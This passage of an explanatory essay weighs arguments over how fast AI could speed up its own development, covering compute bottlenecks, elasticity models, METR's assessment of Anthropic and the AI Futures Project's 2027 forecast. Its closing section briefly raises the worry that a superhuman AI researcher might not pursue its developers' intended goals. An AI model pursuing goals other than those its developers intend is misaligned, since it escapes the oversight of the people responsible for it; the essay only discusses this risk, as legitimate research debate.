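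A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that these don't become more plentiful. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by Josephson's team at the University of Chicago, offers some support. It found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

Forethought replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers could therefore run fewer experiments of nearly that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a fair point against a strict bottleneck, but the number of AI researchers also grew greatly over those years, and their extra work may have made up for the smaller number of large experiments.

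Forethought also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Forethought adds that values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems inconsistent with the table, where the pace at 1,000 times the labour is 10 in one case and 32 in the other.

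Data from AI companies haven't settled the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, reports two analyses. In one, computing power and labour can easily replace each other, so there would be no ceiling. The other accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and finds that the two inputs can hardly replace each other at all. If the two inputs have equal shares, the ceiling would then be about 1, and extra researchers would add almost nothing.

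Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI therefore call for direct tests in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For example, a company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare their progress.

### Would faster progress keep getting faster?

A laboratory could work at ten times the old pace and then slow down. Takeoff can speed up without outside help only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as discoveries get harder to find.

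Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write this condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In their basic model, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating with the number of people and chips held constant if

a + (b × c) > 1

The first term, a, measures how existing algorithms affect the discovery of new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The second term is the feedback loop through AI, where b measures how strongly better algorithms raise a model's capabilities and c measures how strongly more capable models speed up research. If a is 0.4 and the loop adds 0.3, the total is 0.7 and growth slows. If better agents raise the loop's contribution to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

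The condition explains why automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion. Human limits matter here because they lower c, since an agent that loses track of its project or can't judge which result is important does less for research than its test scores suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They found that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggested that the actual gain since coding agents appeared was about 9% per point. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold gain and 9% to a gain of 2.4 times. The paper came out in September 2026, and its evidence suggested that the gain per point was rising.

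Ho and Whitfill's analysis of the same feedback is less favourable. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research, holding it fixed cuts the return on extra research effort to about a third, which leaves it too low for self-sustaining acceleration. The return would be too low even if ρ were 0 and there were no ceiling. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires a strong feedback loop as well as a high ceiling.

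Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect the loop to be strong enough for a while. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The second figure is much lower because returns would eventually run out.

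### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, comparing the period since October 2025 with the nineteen months before it.

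| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |
| Growth on Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth on the index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and stressed that this was very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI still could not produce major advances in the core work of training models without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

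Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone could also be explained by a single jump in progress, followed by a return to the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. This matters for forecasts because a single jump gives no reason to expect another.

Outsiders can't check those models or the redacted evidence, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that this evidence could help other AI developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR said it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding that matters most for takeoff, and readers have to take it on trust.

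METR has some reputation at stake, took no payment, and disclosed what it could not publish. But its figures cover one company's progress on well-specified tasks, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration of its own research a few weeks earlier.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

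### What a doubling implies about researchers

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling each researcher's output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

Better models come from better software and more training compute. If only software speeds up, it has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If these matter equally and ρ is 0, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the increase in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the total increase in labour is ten times.

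Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain, but people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has argued that a large rise in Anthropic's code output implies a smaller rise in research output, though others at METR disagree.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a "time warp bubble" in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A team of ten would achieve much less. At a k of 0.5, Anthropic would have needed a hundred times as many researchers to get the same effect, and Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have done it.

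Under the CES function, this reveals little about how severe the bottleneck is. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labour if ρ is 0, 8 times as much if it is −0.2 and 14 times as much if it is −0.5. Given the uncertainty, staff reports of about a twelvefold increase in labour are consistent with all three. They rule out only a very severe bottleneck, such as a ρ of −1, where the pace could never more than double. The calculation is rough because Anthropic's computing power was presumably growing too.

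*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. METR's result counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. It doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power caps progress at several times today's pace. If ρ is −0.5, Anthropic has already gone from 1 to 2.5 on a scale that stops at 4, so software progress could become only 1.6 times faster than it is now. If ρ is 0, most of the acceleration could still be ahead.

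### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeoff, changed its forecast within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. This is roughly the result if the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 below 4%.

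They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

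| How they made the estimate | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending reports of how much AI multiplies researchers' labour | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research productivity from each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
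| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's figures | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes feedback from automation, which most of the simpler methods leave out. When Lifland and colleagues also required the model's runs to match a smaller effect of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

The methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies. They draw heavily on recent figures from a single company, so an error in those figures would shift several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote quickly and could not determine why their earlier model was so far off. Acceleration should continue if the model was wrong because AI helps research more than they thought, but it might not if AI progress just became easier for a while.

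The full model also rests on a strong assumption about judgment. In the typical run that matches METR's figures, AI already had the "research taste" (the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing) of a median human researcher in September 2026. But METR's tests found models weaker on open-ended work than on work with checkable answers. If AI's taste is still well below the median researcher's, the labour gain must have come mostly from coding and other routine work, and weak taste could delay the final steps to full automation.

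Davidson considers the METR result strong evidence for one part of the forecast, that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed. It is weaker evidence for the other part, that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence, because computing power could still become the bottleneck. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, and writes that "it could still go either way".

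### The case for a slower takeoff

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms more than AI's capabilities will. They accept that AI is transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this argument about the pace of change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. That paper puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

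In medicine, for example, AI might find promising drugs far faster than people do, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and because each drug has to be tested for safety. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI cut the discovery time to nothing, the whole process would still take seven years, making it only about 1.4 times as fast. This is another case of Amdahl's law, and much of the remaining time depends on how long patients' bodies take to respond.

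Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and how regulators could work faster. Those changes need laws, evidence and public trust, which a million more AI researchers can't supply directly.

They also question whether the acceleration has been measured in the right abilities. Most evaluations of AI's progress towards improving itself use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their own project, CRUX, leading agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

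This is the most direct evidence against the forecast for 2027, because it tests the kind of work a superhuman AI researcher would have to do. But the agents may have been weaker than the models Anthropic uses internally. AI can also speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions, as METR describes happening at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

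A different objection is that research skill comes from experience. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data would definitely slow an intelligence explosion. Designing experiments, developing taste and directing dozens of agents each take real-world practice. Today's agents can't easily get this practice because they don't keep what they learn from one project to the next. Davidson replies in the same article that "the market economy will find a way", since companies will pay for whatever data they lack. Companies can pay for people's time and records, but they would still have to wait months for the lessons of a six-month project.

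If computing power proves to be the limit, the obvious response is to build more of it. The argument would then be about the physical world, as Sotala expected, because companies would have to build chip factories and power stations. Fast thinking helps much less with those than with software. Cunningham and colleagues note that shortages of electricity and capital could slow the growth of computing power, and that algorithmic progress has historically depended on that growth.

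### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree on more than their opposing conclusions suggest. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to improve quickly, and Davidson considers a compute bottleneck very plausible. Few of them dispute that agents work faster than people and are easy to copy, so pointing out the human limits that agents lack does less to settle the argument than a reader of Sotala's list might expect.

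One real disagreement is about how fast progress would be if research labour grew far beyond anything yet observed. With 100 times the labour, values of ρ between −0.5 and 0 make progress 3 to 10 times as fast as at the start. With a million times the labour, the range widens to between 4 and 1,000 times as fast. Progress over the next year might therefore fit both sides' expectations even if one side is badly wrong about later progress.

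They also disagree about whether models that get better at checkable tasks will also gain the judgment that research needs. If they do, the trends that Lifland and colleagues extend measure roughly the right thing. Otherwise, models could keep scoring higher on the index while people still have to decide what to try, and c in the feedback loop would stop rising.

Some of the dispute comes from using "takeoff" for two different events. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with what happens inside an AI company, where a model that outperforms every human researcher could exist before hospitals or courts had changed at all. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to ensure that such a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Slow clinical trials are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases, but not a reason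 to dismiss this worry. Kapoor and colleagues would respond to it with a broad set of defences, of which they consider society's resilience the most neglected. Those defences depend on the institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe as slow, so a fast takeoff inside one company would leave little time to build the defences.
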